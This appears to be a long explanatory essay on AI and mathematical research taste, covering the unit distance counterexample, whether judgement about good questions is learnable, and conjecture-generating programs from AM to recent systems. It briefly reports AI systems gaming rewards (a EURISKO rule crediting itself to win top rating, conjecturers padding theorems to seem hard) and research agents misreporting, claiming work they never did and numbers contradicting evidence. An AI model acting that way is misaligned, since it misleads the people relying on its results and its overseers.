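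Almost everybody had believed the unit distance conjecture. Lean's *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false* attributes this partly to a 2025 theorem that proves a matching bound for typical ways of measuring distance other than the usual one. Gowers's reason came from a related problem about how few different distances n points can have. If 100 points had only 50 different distances, then some distance would have to occur at least 99 times among the 4,950 pairs. So a limit on how often one distance can repeat implies that there must be many different distances. Larry Guth and Nets Katz proved in another way that there are many, and Gowers took the truth of this consequence as a sign that the conjecture would eventually be proved too, but it turned out to be false.

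A few people had looked for a counterexample. Jacob Tsimerman briefly tried number systems of bounded degree, but found the idea of letting the degree grow "very scary". Will Sawin points out that the natural generalisation, which fixes the number system, gives exactly Erdős's bound for every system, so it gives no reason to try a sequence of systems. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that a group with the right expertise would have found a counterexample in about the time that the nine contributors spent on the AI proof, but that nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group. So mathematicians were wrong about whether the conjecture was true and how hard it would be to settle.

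They were not obviously wrong about its fruitfulness. In April 2026 Bloom had put the problem on a list of the top ten Erdős problems, partly to show that many Erdős problems have led to deep new techniques. Afterwards he gave a "moderated yes" to the question of whether the counterexample had taught people something new. The counterexample showed that number theory is much more useful in discrete geometry than mathematicians had suspected, but it didn't produce the powerful geometric tools that a proof would probably have needed. Guth and Katz's work on the distinct distances problem did produce such tools, which led to solutions of many further problems. Erdős had offered $500 for each of the two problems, so his prizes didn't indicate which would be more fruitful.

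### What such cases can and cannot show

We can't estimate a success rate from these few cases, which are a biased sample because historians write about the problems that people remember. Suppose experts dismiss 1,000 problems and are right about 990 of them. If the other ten become famous, the history books will contain ten dismissals, all mistaken, even though the experts were right 99% of the time. The bias can also run the other way, since people easily forget a prediction that came to nothing.

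Another problem with famous lists is that they change what people work on. Hilbert's ninth problem looks prescient partly because generations of number theorists worked on it, and they did so partly because it was Hilbert's. Separating his foresight from his influence would require comparing his problems with equally promising ones he left out. AI could strengthen this effect. Daniel Litt observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics so far has come from going through entire problem lists and solving some of the entries, so being on a list now helps determine whether a problem gets any attention.

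The cases show that fruitfulness is sometimes foreseeable. Gauss backed reciprocity for reasons that other mathematicians could examine, such as its links to subjects that seemed distant, and those reasons held up. The clearest failures were in judging tractability and truth. This matters for training a judge on historical verdicts, because Hilbert's ranking would be a bad label for which of the three problems to attempt first but has no bearing on which was most worth solving.

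### Does the fruit come from the struggle?

If new concepts come from people's failed attempts, then a problem that AI solves easily may produce fewer of them. In Collas's version of this argument, the product of mathematical work is human understanding, which each person has to rebuild by working through the material, and theorems and proofs are only the residue. A counterexample rules out a wrong branch but doesn't show where to look next, so its only value is "the horizon it opens". The history of the four colour theorem fits this well, because Kempe would have had no reason to invent his chains if someone had given Guthrie a correct computer proof in 1852.

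The argument applies only to hidden fruit, because any correct proof brings the visible kind, however little anyone struggled to find it.

The work that followed the unit distance result is the best available evidence on hidden fruit, and much of it counts against the argument. Nine mathematicians soon published a shorter version of the proof, whose explicit exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, raised the exponent to 1.014, and by July the record was above 1.035. Tao also describes a construction found with Anthropic's Mythos model that needs less number theory and gives a weaker bound, halfway between Erdős's and OpenAI's. Cosmin Pohoata proposed names for the two strategies, "horizontal amplification" for using more primes and "vertical amplification" for raising the degree, which is a small example of a new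 concept coming out of an answer that took little effort to get.

About a week after the announcement, mathematicians used the same idea to settle another old question. It concerns how many different sums and products can be made from two members of a set of numbers, possibly the same one twice. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} has 7 sums and 9 products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} has 10 sums and 7 products. Erdős conjectured in the 1970s that for large sets at least one of the two counts must be nearly as large as the square of the set's size. In *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) disproved this for real numbers, again using number systems of growing degree. They write that the AI counterexample inspired them to return to the idea, and that the proof was almost entirely their own work.

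Their result leaves the original case of whole numbers open. *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* (Lemley and Chew, 2026) proves that constructions of this type cannot give counterexamples in any single fixed number system, so the follow-up work has begun to show the method's limits as well as its uses. *Congruent copies of finite patterns in planar point sets* (2026) extends the method from pairs of points to larger patterns. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) uses similar number systems on a different geometric question, and its author credits GPT-5.6 Pro with an important role in developing the proof. Because an AI system did part of that follow-up work too, it is less clear how much understanding people gained.

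The other AI results of 2026 have had less time to lead to further work. The October release included a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where there should be none under the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues quote a view that the proof contained "nothing much" original, yet they list an outside follow-up paper, and four other papers in the release cite the proof. The proof of the full hypothesis superseded it about six weeks later. In July, Alpöge refuted the Jacobian conjecture, an old statement about when one polynomial transformation can be reversed by another. Collas presents refutation as mere pruning, but notes that mathematicians then began asking what they could learn about the original statement from the counterexample. Lakatos thought refutations become fruitful in this way.

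Where the unit distance result brought fewer new tools than people had hoped, the reason may be that it needed few new ideas, rather than that it took little effort to find. Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. For the counterexample, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to try number systems of increasing degree. He guesses that Guth and Katz's proof would need a much longer series of hints, because it contains several surprising ideas. If so, the counterexample would have brought no more new tools if a person had found it after years of effort.

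In the follow-up work, people also struggled after the answer arrived instead of before it. Mathematicians checked the AI proof, simplified it and worked out why it succeeds, which Bloom considers a vital part of the achievement. But the unit distance counterexample was one very famous result, and hundreds of results in one day are unlikely to get the same attention. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that Tao, in his talk at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, warned that proofs may start to arrive faster than people can process them. Gowers fears that within a decade or two the literature could grow enormously while no human community truly understands it.

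People had also worked on unit distances for eighty years before the AI model did. They had developed the geometric methods behind the upper bounds, and they knew the neighbouring problems well enough to see within days where else the new idea might apply. Bloom, Sawin and their colleagues were returning to a possibility they already had in mind. None of this would be true of a question that an AI system poses one day and answers the next. The argument from struggle is most plausible for such questions, and the follow-up to a famous old problem can't test it on them. A fairer test would compare the research that follows from AI answers to new questions with the research that follows from human answers to similar ones, over years rather than months.

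## Is this kind of judgement something that can be learned?

Gauss's success with reciprocity suggests that some people can tell in advance which questions will be fruitful. The argument that a machine could learn to do the same has four premises:

1. People acquire research taste through experience.
2. Their choices leave records.
3. The records carry information about quality, and not only about fashion.
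4. What a learner picks up from the records holds for questions unlike the past ones.

If all four hold, a program that is good at finding patterns should be able to learn some research taste from the archive. If one fails, a machine might still learn taste in another way, such as by posing questions, working on them and seeing what results.

### How people come by it

W. I. B. Beveridge, an animal pathologist at Cambridge, described scientific taste in a book quoted in The Marginalian's *On Scientific Taste*. Someone with taste feels that a line of work is worth following, "perhaps without knowing why". Beveridge thought that people may be born with different amounts of taste but can cultivate it, for example by reading about how others made discoveries. He also thought that only results can show whether a person's taste is reliable.

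Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, thinks research taste is mostly learned. Nanda compares learning it to training a neural network, which starts out bad and improves with data, but researchers get very little data. They may find out within hours or days whether an experiment was well designed, but only after months whether the project was a good idea, so their judgement about experiments matures first. Nanda advises novices to guess a mentor's answer before asking, and to study the cases where they guessed wrong. Nanda also warns that people usually become confident in their taste long before it is accurate.

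Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, held that "we can know more than we can tell", and called such knowledge tacit. An apprentice picks it up by watching a master at work, including rules that the master could not state. Polanyi thought that finding a good problem depends on tacit knowledge. Plato had asked how anyone can look for something unknown: if you know what it is, you don't need to look, and if you don't, you won't recognise it when you find it. Polanyi answered that a researcher can sense something hidden before being able to say what it is, an ability that no programmer could write down as rules.

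But a program that learns from examples doesn't need the rules. One of Polanyi's main examples of tacit knowledge was recognising a face, and programs now do this well after learning from labelled photographs. Research judgement may be tacit in the same way. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) had models predict which of four journal tiers had published a management paper, given only its research question and theoretical framing. Models that learned directly from examples were right 55% to 59% of the time, compared with 40% for one that learned to reason before answering. Polanyi's objection still has some force, because research questions, unlike photographs of faces, don't come with labels that everyone accepts.

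Experience may mostly increase confidence rather than accuracy. Gong and colleagues gave the same task to 48 editors and editorial board members, who averaged 36.2%, and to 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, who averaged 31.7%. Guessing would give 25%. Neither career stage, familiarity with the topic, nor confidence predicted accuracy. Journal tier is only a proxy for quality, and mathematicians may do better than management scholars, but the result is a reason not to assume that experience improves judgement.

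### What the archive leaves out

Mathematicians record the questions they choose in problem lists, prize offers, letters and, above all, published papers, but they rarely record the ones they turn down. Someone who considers a question for a week and then drops it publishes nothing about it. If Poincaré was right that most worthless combinations never reach the conscious mind, much of the selection leaves no record.

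A program trained only on questions people pursued has no bad questions to compare them with. Its developers can add some, such as random statements about whole numbers, but then the program only has to learn that mathematicians prefer problems like Goldbach's conjecture to trivial ones. To be useful, it has to learn to distinguish the questions a good mathematician took up from those the same person nearly took up.

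Authors also frame their questions with hindsight. They often discover what they can prove and then write an introduction that makes their question look like the natural one to ask. Deleting the results from such a paper, as Gong and colleagues did, doesn't restore the question to what it was before anyone had an answer.

Some rejected questions survive. Hilbert left a 24th problem, about finding the simplest proof of a theorem, off his famous list, and the historian Rüdiger Thiele found it in Hilbert's notebooks about a century later. Referees' reports and failed grant applications contain many more rejected questions, but most are confidential. On the website MathOverflow, mathematicians vote on one another's questions, often before anyone has answered them, and many low-scoring questions stay online. So there are records to learn from, but they have the fewest examples of near misses,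 which a judge of questions would need most.

### The joint verdict of good judges

David Hume dealt with a similar difficulty about art in his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*. People disagree about poems, and no rule settles who is right. Hume's standard was the joint verdict of good judges, people with good sense and fine perception who have practised, compared many works and freed themselves from prejudice. He illustrated fine perception with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom.

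Later mathematics can sometimes be used to check whether a question was worth asking. Gauss could not have seen the general theory that grew out of reciprocity, so its success is evidence that he had detected something real.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, appeal to Hume to justify training a model on citations, which they treat as a community's verdict. This stretches Hume's idea a good deal, because citation counts give every author a vote and Hume thought good critics were rare. Working scientists also aren't free of prejudice in his sense. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to rate ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. The 6,749 who took part favoured ideas that resembled their own and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether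 it was new.

Many imperfect judges can be reliable together if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose each of 101 mathematicians picks the better of two questions 60% of the time. The majority is right about 98% of the time if they judge independently, but only 60% of the time if they all follow one prominent colleague, even though the vote is then unanimous.

### Choices that make themselves come true

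Fashion can also change the outcome that is supposed to test it. In a 2009 article on when to trust intuition, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to sense which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients. His predictions came true because he was infecting the people he suspected.

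Calling a question important can make it important by attracting work to it. Hilbert's fame, for example, helped attract the work that made his ninth problem important. The resulting importance is real, but another question might have become just as important with the same attention.

Self-fulfilling success can last, so time doesn't always separate quality from fashion. Hume expected that it would, since a bad poet may be in vogue for a while but not for ever. An urn with one red ball and one black ball can model two equally good research questions. Each new researcher draws a ball, works on the question of that colour, and puts the ball back with another of the same colour, so work attracts more work. The share of red balls varies a lot at first and then settles permanently, with every value between 0 and 100% equally likely. In one case out of five, one of the questions ends up with more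 than 90% of the work.

A better question can eventually attract most of the work if each piece of work on it leads to more further work than a piece on a worse question does. If red stands for the better question and every red draw adds two red balls instead of one, red's share approaches 100%, however far behind it starts. But that can take a long time, and until then the worse question may have the better record.

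In a 2006 experiment, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts found that a song's success depended on both luck and merit. About 14,000 people listened to unfamiliar songs and could download the ones they liked. The researchers divided most of them into eight groups, in which people could see how often others in their own group had downloaded each song. The rest saw no counts, and their choices served as the measure of a song's quality. A song could do well in one group and poorly in another, but the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. If mathematics works like this, historical records are informative about very good and very bad questions but unreliable about the many in between.

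During the Cold War, Soviet and Western mathematicians worked in fairly separate communities, which is rare in mathematics. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow independently arrived at what became the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Neither was following the other's fashion, but they drew on the same earlier mathematics, and historians are more likely to remember coincidences than questions that only one side cared about. Comparing how Soviet and Western mathematicians rated many questions in the same years would be better evidence than a single case.

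### When the questions change

The historian Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that a scientific community's shared framework, its paradigm, supplies its standard for which problems are worth solving. A revolution changes that standard, so old problems may become irrelevant and problems that seemed trivial may become central. An AI system that had learned the old standard would then misjudge which questions are worth asking, probably with high confidence.

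Mathematicians' views about which questions are worth asking may change even though proved theorems remain true. In the 1870s many algebraists worked on invariants, expressions such as b² − 4ac that stay essentially the same after a change of variables in ax² + bxy + cy². They mainly tried to calculate complete lists of basic invariants for more and more complicated expressions. In 1888 Hilbert proved that a finite list exists in a very general class of cases, without calculating one. Interest in the calculations soon declined, but a program trained on the journals of 1880 would have gone on recommending them. Its advice would have looked bad for decades, then somewhat better when geometry and computer algebra revived parts of the subject in the second half of the twentieth century.

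AI may be causing another change of this kind. As it makes hard, important questions possible to answer, it weakens the case for preferring easy, minor ones. A program that learned from mathematicians' past choices would still favour the easy questions after the reason for doing so had gone.

In a later essay, Kuhn listed five values that scientists keep through revolutions: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Scientists differ over how to weigh and apply them. These are values for choosing theories, but mathematicians' standards for questions seem to last as well. Hilbert in 1900 and Gowers a century later both valued problems that seemed to require new methods. A program that had learned to recognise such standards would be more likely to stay useful after a revolution than one that had learned which topics were popular.

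Trained models keep their skill for a short time after their training data ends, but some of it fades over longer periods. Tong and colleagues' judge picked the more cited of two papers 83.1% of the time when the papers came from the year after its training data ended. One of Gong and colleagues' models, trained on records from 2015 to 2020, scored 46.7% on management papers from after June 2025, while the same kind of model trained on recent records scored 58.3%. The older model labelled about 50% too many papers exceptional, apparently because journals had raised their standards. Neither test covers a change as large as a scientific revolution.

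### Feedback that takes decades

Kahneman had spent much of his career studying experts' errors and Klein had studied their successes, but they agreed on when an intuition deserves trust. The environment has to be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and the expert needs long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or make long-term political forecasts don't, however confident they feel.

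Mathematics is fairly regular. Theorems don't change, and some cues, such as links to subjects that seemed distant, have predicted fruitfulness before. But feedback is slow and scarce. Suppose a mathematician chooses a new main project every two years for forty years, and it takes twenty years to see whether a choice was fruitful. The mathematician makes the first ten choices without knowing how any of them turned out, and by retirement knows the outcomes of only about ten. That isn't enough to learn much from, or even to check whether the mathematician has any taste. It takes roughly 150 outcomes to reliably tell someone who picks the better of two questions 60% of the time from someone who guesses.

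The same mathematician decides several times a week which approach to try next and often finds out within days whether it works, which adds up to thousands of lessons in a career. So mathematicians' intuitions are probably trustworthy about approaches but much less so about importance. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise. It can mislead people, because an expert's skill at one task makes their opinion on the other sound authoritative.

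People can also learn from how other people's questions turned out. A program has an advantage here because it can read most of what survives from the history of mathematics, while a person can study only a little. But if it takes thirty years to tell whether a question was worth asking, the newest usable examples in 2026 date from 1996, which brings back Kuhn's problem. However much data developers have, they can include more recent questions only by relying on earlier signs of success, such as citations after three years, and those may mostly reflect how many people were already working on related problems.

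### A "growing chasm"

If slow and unclear feedback is what holds machines back, they should do much better on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think this is happening and describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly.

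They cite an experiment in which all three of them took part. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an AI agent the central question of each of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and both were clearly rejected.

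This is only partial evidence about research taste, because people had supplied the questions. The agents proposed directions much like those the original authors had taken. Their judgement failed later, when they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing course.

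*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) also used research directions supplied by scientists. Agents wrote 135 follow-up papers, none of which met the scientists' conditions. Of these, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agents had never done or reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. These are failures of execution and honesty more than of judgement about which questions to ask.

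METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a test that comes closer to choosing questions: it asked models to design new evaluations, which involves deciding what is worth measuring. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

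These results are good evidence of a gap, but not evidence that it is growing. To show that, researchers would have to repeat the same open-ended tests on successive models, as Kapoor and colleagues plan to do. Kirgis and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and stronger models have come out since.

A gap in performance also doesn't show that judgement is unlearnable. Developers have concentrated on tasks that can be checked automatically, so models would lag on other tasks even if those were just as learnable. Suitable training may close some of the gap. Evans found that the leading models agreed only weakly with scientists' ratings of ideas, while a much smaller model trained on such ratings did up to 27% better.

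### What evidence would settle it

How much a program needs the premises depends on its aim. It could match experts' verdicts even if those verdicts were pure fashion. Even if only people can settle what matters, it might predict what they will decide. Forecasting can also succeed on fashion alone, because self-fulfilling choices are easy to predict for anyone who knows what is fashionable. But to improve on the experts, a program has to be right about questions that nobody has made important yet, so the records must contain information about quality.

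| Premise | Matching | Forecasting | Improving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People acquire taste through experience | For: experienced mathematicians agree with one another more than students do. Against: they agree no more than students. | For: their dated predictions come true more often than students' do. Against: both groups do equally well. | For: when they back unpopular questions, they succeed more often than students who do so. Against: they succeed no more often. |
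| Choices leave records | For: a program that has only written records can predict new expert verdicts. Against: it also needs what experts say in private. | For: archives hold many dated choices, including rejections, with known outcomes. Against: they hold too few rejections to reveal how often experts were wrong. | For: archives hold neglected questions that later proved valuable. Against: such questions left no trace until someone answered them. |
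| Records carry information about quality | For: experts rate a question the same when they don't know who asked it. Against: their ratings follow the name. | For: past choices predict later results even among questions that got equal attention. Against: the link disappears once attention is equal. | For: when researchers assign effort at random, the questions that a judge trained on records rates highly lead to more. Against: they lead to no more than the others. |
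| Lessons hold for unfamiliar questions | For: a program agrees with experts in fields it never trained on. Against: it falls to chance there. | For: a program that has only old records predicts results on the far side of a change in taste. Against: it only predicts more of the same. | For: questions that the program picks and experts reject lead to more new mathematics than the experts' own picks. Against: they lead to less. |

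The most direct way to avoid the typhoid doctor's problem is to assign effort to questions at random, so that a question's reputation can't affect how much work it gets. Few mathematicians would spend years on a question chosen at random, but an AI system can attempt one for a few hundred dollars, so researchers could now do this for hundreds of questions at once. The attention that answers get is harder to assign at random, because people choose which results to build on.

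## Programs that generate conjectures and measure their interest

An AI system can judge which questions are interesting without learning this from past research. Since the 1970s, researchers have built programs that invent their own concepts and conjectures. Each program needs a rule for deciding what to keep, because a computer can list true statements endlessly and almost none are worth reading.

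### AM and EURISKO

Douglas Lenat's AM, or Automated Mathematician (1976), started with about a hundred concepts involving sets and lists. It kept a list of possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and always did the one with the highest score. The scores came from rules that Lenat had written by hand. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) counts 243 of them. According to *What makes a theorem interesting?*, some rules rated a concept by how many examples it had, or by its links to concepts that already had high ratings. Another rule was to examine the inputs for which a function takes an extreme value. AM applied this rule to the function that lists a number's divisors and so found the numbers with exactly two divisors, the primes. It later stated Goldbach's conjecture.

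Critics doubted that AM deserved the credit, and Lenat partly agreed. In 1984 he and John Seely Brown explained that AM stored each concept as a short program in the language Lisp and made new concepts by small edits. For example, a Lisp program can test whether two lists are equal by comparing their first items and then the rest of the lists. If an edit deletes the first comparison, the program tests only whether the lists have the same length, which is how AM arrived at the idea of number. Lisp definitions are so close to mathematical ones that small edits often produce something meaningful. In a different notation, the same 243 rules would probably have produced mostly nonsense. Also in 1984, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna compared Lenat's description of AM with the program itself. The two differed so much that readers could not tell which discoveries came from the general rules.

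AM stopped producing good ideas once it reached numbers, because its rules were mostly about sets. Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could also edit and rate its own rules. One rule got the top rating by finding other highly rated rules and adding its own name to their lists of discoverers, an early case of Goodhart's law. EURISKO's best-known success was winning a war-game tournament in 1981, though Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit.

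### Graffiti's rule on three graphs

Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti, from the 1980s, proposed inequalities between quantities that describe a graph, a network of points and lines. It selected them with a rule that needed no ratings. In its simplest form, the rule kept an inequality only if it held for all stored graphs and gave a tighter bound than every earlier inequality on at least one stored graph.

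Suppose the program has stored three graphs with four points each: a complete graph, with a line between every two points; a path, with the points joined in a row; and a star, with one centre joined to the other three. It is looking for upper bounds on α, the largest number of points that can be chosen with no line between any two of them. It can use n, the number of points; m, the number of lines; δ, the smallest number of lines at any point; and μ, the largest number of lines that can be chosen with no two sharing an end.

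| Candidate | Complete graph (α = 1) | Path (α = 2) | Star (α = 3) | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α ≤ n − 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Keep: no violation, and no earlier bound to beat |
| α ≤ n ÷ 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Reject: the star violates it |
| α ≤ m | 6 | 3 | 3 | Reject: no violation, but never below 3 |
| α ≤ n − δ | 1 | 3 | 3 | Keep: tighter on the complete graph |
| α ≤ n − μ | 2 | 2 | 3 | Keep: tighter on the path |

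The last two bounds hold for every graph, because a chosen point has at least δ neighbours, none of which can be chosen, and each of the μ separate lines has at least one end that isn't chosen. At least one of them equals α on each of the three stored graphs, so the program will keep no more bounds until somebody adds a graph. Adding a ring of five points would restart the search, because both bounds give 3 there and α is 2.

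With so few graphs, the program also keeps false conjectures. Suppose the second candidate had been that α is at most one more than the number of points with a single line. This upper bound is 1, 3 and 4 on the stored graphs, so the program would have kept the conjecture. But on the ring the bound is 1, which is less than α.

The rule is good at removing redundant conjectures but doesn't measure importance. A contrived formula passes as easily as a natural one if it is slightly tighter on one graph. Fajtlowicz therefore deleted the conjectures he thought trivial and circulated the rest, and well-known graph theorists worked on them. In 1988 Fan Chung proved one of the best known, that the average distance between points in a connected graph is never more than α. A conjecture from Randy Davila's later program TxGraffiti, that α ≤ μ whenever every point has the same nonzero number of lines,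 also led to a published theorem.

### HR's scores

Simon Colton's HR, from the late 1990s, takes its name from Hardy and Ramanujan. It builds concepts from older ones with a small set of production rules and conjectures, for example, that two concepts with the same known examples are equivalent. It chooses what to develop by adding up several scores. Two of them, as Tsoukalas and colleagues write them, are:

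applicability = examples ÷ (examples + non-examples)

comprehensibility = 1 ÷ number of steps needed to construct the concept

Other measures give higher scores to concepts that have few inputs, that HR has already used to build many other concepts, or that sort the examples in a new way.

HR's best-known invention is the refactorable numbers, which are divisible by the number of their divisors. For example, 12 has six divisors and is divisible by 6. Seven of the numbers up to 30 are refactorable (1, 2, 8, 9, 12, 18 and 24), so the concept's applicability, the proportion of numbers that qualify, is 7 ÷ 30, or 0.23. The primes score 0.33 and the even numbers 0.5. Numbers that equal themselves score 1, so ranking concepts by applicability alone would favour a trivial one.

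Refactorable numbers have some pretty properties. For example, an odd one must be a perfect square, because its number of divisors must be odd and only squares have an odd number of divisors. Colton later learned that two mathematicians had defined the same numbers in 1990. So the idea can appeal to people, although few mathematicians have needed it since.

### Compression, proof length and difficulty

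Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a measure that needs no mathematical knowledge. A learner stores what it has seen in compressed form, and an observation is interesting if it helps the learner compress everything better:

reward = compressed length before learning − compressed length after learning

Random noise and familiar patterns both score zero, the first because it can't be compressed and the second because the learner already uses them. Useful definitions score well. For example, an expression of 50 symbols that occurs 20 times takes up 1,000 symbols. Replacing it with a one-symbol name takes 20 symbols plus about 51 for the definition, which saves 929. *Compression is all you need* (2026) applies a similar idea to libraries of formal mathematics, scoring an item highly if it compresses a lot itself or if other frequently used items depend on it. But finding the best compression takes a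 lot of computation, because it requires searching through possible definitions.

Dull patterns that compress a great deal of data are easy to find. For example, a learner might store a table of whether each of the first billion numbers ends in 7. When it notices the rule, it can replace the table with one line and earn an enormous reward for a trivial fact.

The reward also comes only after the learning, but someone choosing a question has to predict it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, therefore define interestingness as a prediction of future progress. They prove that in their model the expected progress depends exponentially on how recent the last breakthrough was. If mathematics behaves similarly, a recent breakthrough is a good reason to enter a subject, but this doesn't help anyone find a subject that hasn't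 had a breakthrough yet.

Patel, Rammal and colleagues (2026) use a simpler measure for theorems:

ratio = length of proof ÷ length of statement

A theorem with a 40-symbol statement and a 2,000-symbol proof scores 50, the length of the proof divided by the length of the statement. The score is meant to reflect the work saved by quoting the theorem instead of going through its proof. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) develops a related idea of efficiency, in which important theorems have simple statements but complicated proofs.

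Routine calculations score well on this ratio too. Stating the billionth digit of π takes one line, but proving it takes a huge calculation. Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes scores badly because its proof takes only a few lines. As with Hardy's idea of depth, a new proof can also change a theorem's score. The ratio only partly matches what mathematicians single out. A more basic problem for choosing questions is that an unproved conjecture has no proof to measure.

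Other systems reward conjectures that are barely provable. Gabriel Poesia and colleagues (2024) trained a conjecturer and a prover together, starting from nothing but axioms, and rewarded statements that the prover could prove but only with difficulty. A common version of this reward, which *CompassPlay* (2026) includes among the methods it compares, is:

reward = 1 − share of attempts in which the prover succeeds

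The conjecturer receives a reward of about 0.94 for a conjecture that the prover proves once in 16 attempts, and 0 for one that it always proves. Systems of this kind normally give no reward for a conjecture that the prover never proves, because it may be false. As the prover improves, it proves the same conjectures more often and the reward for them falls, so the conjecturer has to keep finding harder ones.

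This makes good training material, but the conjecturer can also make a simple fact difficult to prove by adding irrelevant conditions. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, note that conjecturers tend to produce "artificially complex" theorems in practice, and propose a measure of diversity to counter this. They also prove that if theorems are well enough connected by similarity, a conjecturer that moves at random between neighbouring theorems is enough to make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially, though most of those theorems could still be worthless.

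CompassPlay rewards a conjecture if training on it would change the prover in the same direction as training on the proof of a chosen target theorem. This should discourage padding, but the list of 3,323 targets now determines which conjectures count as important.

Programs that generate conjectures may have to produce some trivial ones. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) argues that a generator that can check whether a statement is valid, but not whether it is valuable, can reach unfamiliar valuable statements only by also producing correct but trivial ones. If so, generators will always need a separate filter to remove the trivial statements.

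### Searching for a measure

Tsoukalas and colleagues used a computer search to find a measure of interest rather than writing one by hand. A language model writes short programs that score concepts, and each program guides an agent that builds up a theory from basic definitions. The search keeps the best programs, and the language model tries to improve them. In number theory, a program's score is the number of items its agent finds on a list of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook. For a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements, here 27), the list has 67 items. The following table gives the average number of listed items found in 60-second runs.

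| How the agent scored concepts | From zero, "next number" and equality | From basic arithmetic | Finite field |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| HR's comprehensibility | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Programs GPT-4o wrote in one go | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Evolved programs (FunSearch) | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| Evolved programs that share reusable parts (EvoAbstract) | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

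Evolved programs clearly beat HR's best single score, which beat what GPT-4o wrote without feedback. Starting from arithmetic, the agent reached powers and primes. But even the best average was only 13% of the list. The agent found definitions much more easily than conjectures. One of the best programs scored the concept of equality too highly because it is useful at the start, and this filled the theory with redundant or vacuous statements. The language models used are now old, so repeating the work with newer ones would probably give better results.

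The program is rewarded for rediscovering what a textbook already contains, which trains it to match human choices in elementary mathematics. Even a better score wouldn't mean it was better at judging which new questions are interesting. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) has the same limitation, because its agents rediscovered homology, a way of counting holes that grew partly out of Euler's formula and that mathematicians have valued for over a century.

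### Moonshine, MECA and a graph of theorems

Conjecture-making agents built in 2026 mostly leave it to language models to judge which conjectures are interesting. *Moonshine* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes an agent that extracts the central idea of a classical problem and applies it to different objects. Its example starts from the Jacobian conjecture. A function of one variable whose slope is positive everywhere never takes the same value twice. For several variables, the corresponding condition is that the Jacobian determinant is positive everywhere, but that doesn't guarantee this. The map from (x, y) to (eˣ cos y, eˣ sin y) satisfies the condition and still repeats its values whenever y increases by 2π.

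Moonshine conjectured that the condition is enough for a simple neural network with n inputs, n outputs and one middle layer of N units. The proof takes only a few lines if N = n. For N = n + 1, Moonshine found one proof using GPT-5.5-pro and another using DeepSeek-V4-pro. Both depend on the fact that two inputs with the same output can differ in only one direction in the middle layer. This fails for N ≥ n + 2, where the conjecture is open. Alpöge refuted the classical conjecture a month later, but that doesn't settle Moonshine's. The classical conjecture is about polynomials with a constant determinant, and Chen and Jiang show that the determinant of a network with N > n is never a non-zero constant.

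The question is precise and looks new, but there is reason to doubt the conjecture for large N. Wide networks can approximate almost any smooth map on a bounded region, including the repeating one above. So the conjecture can hold only if the determinant of every such approximation is zero or negative somewhere outside that region. Chen and Jiang call the conjecture meaningful but report no outside opinion on whether it is.

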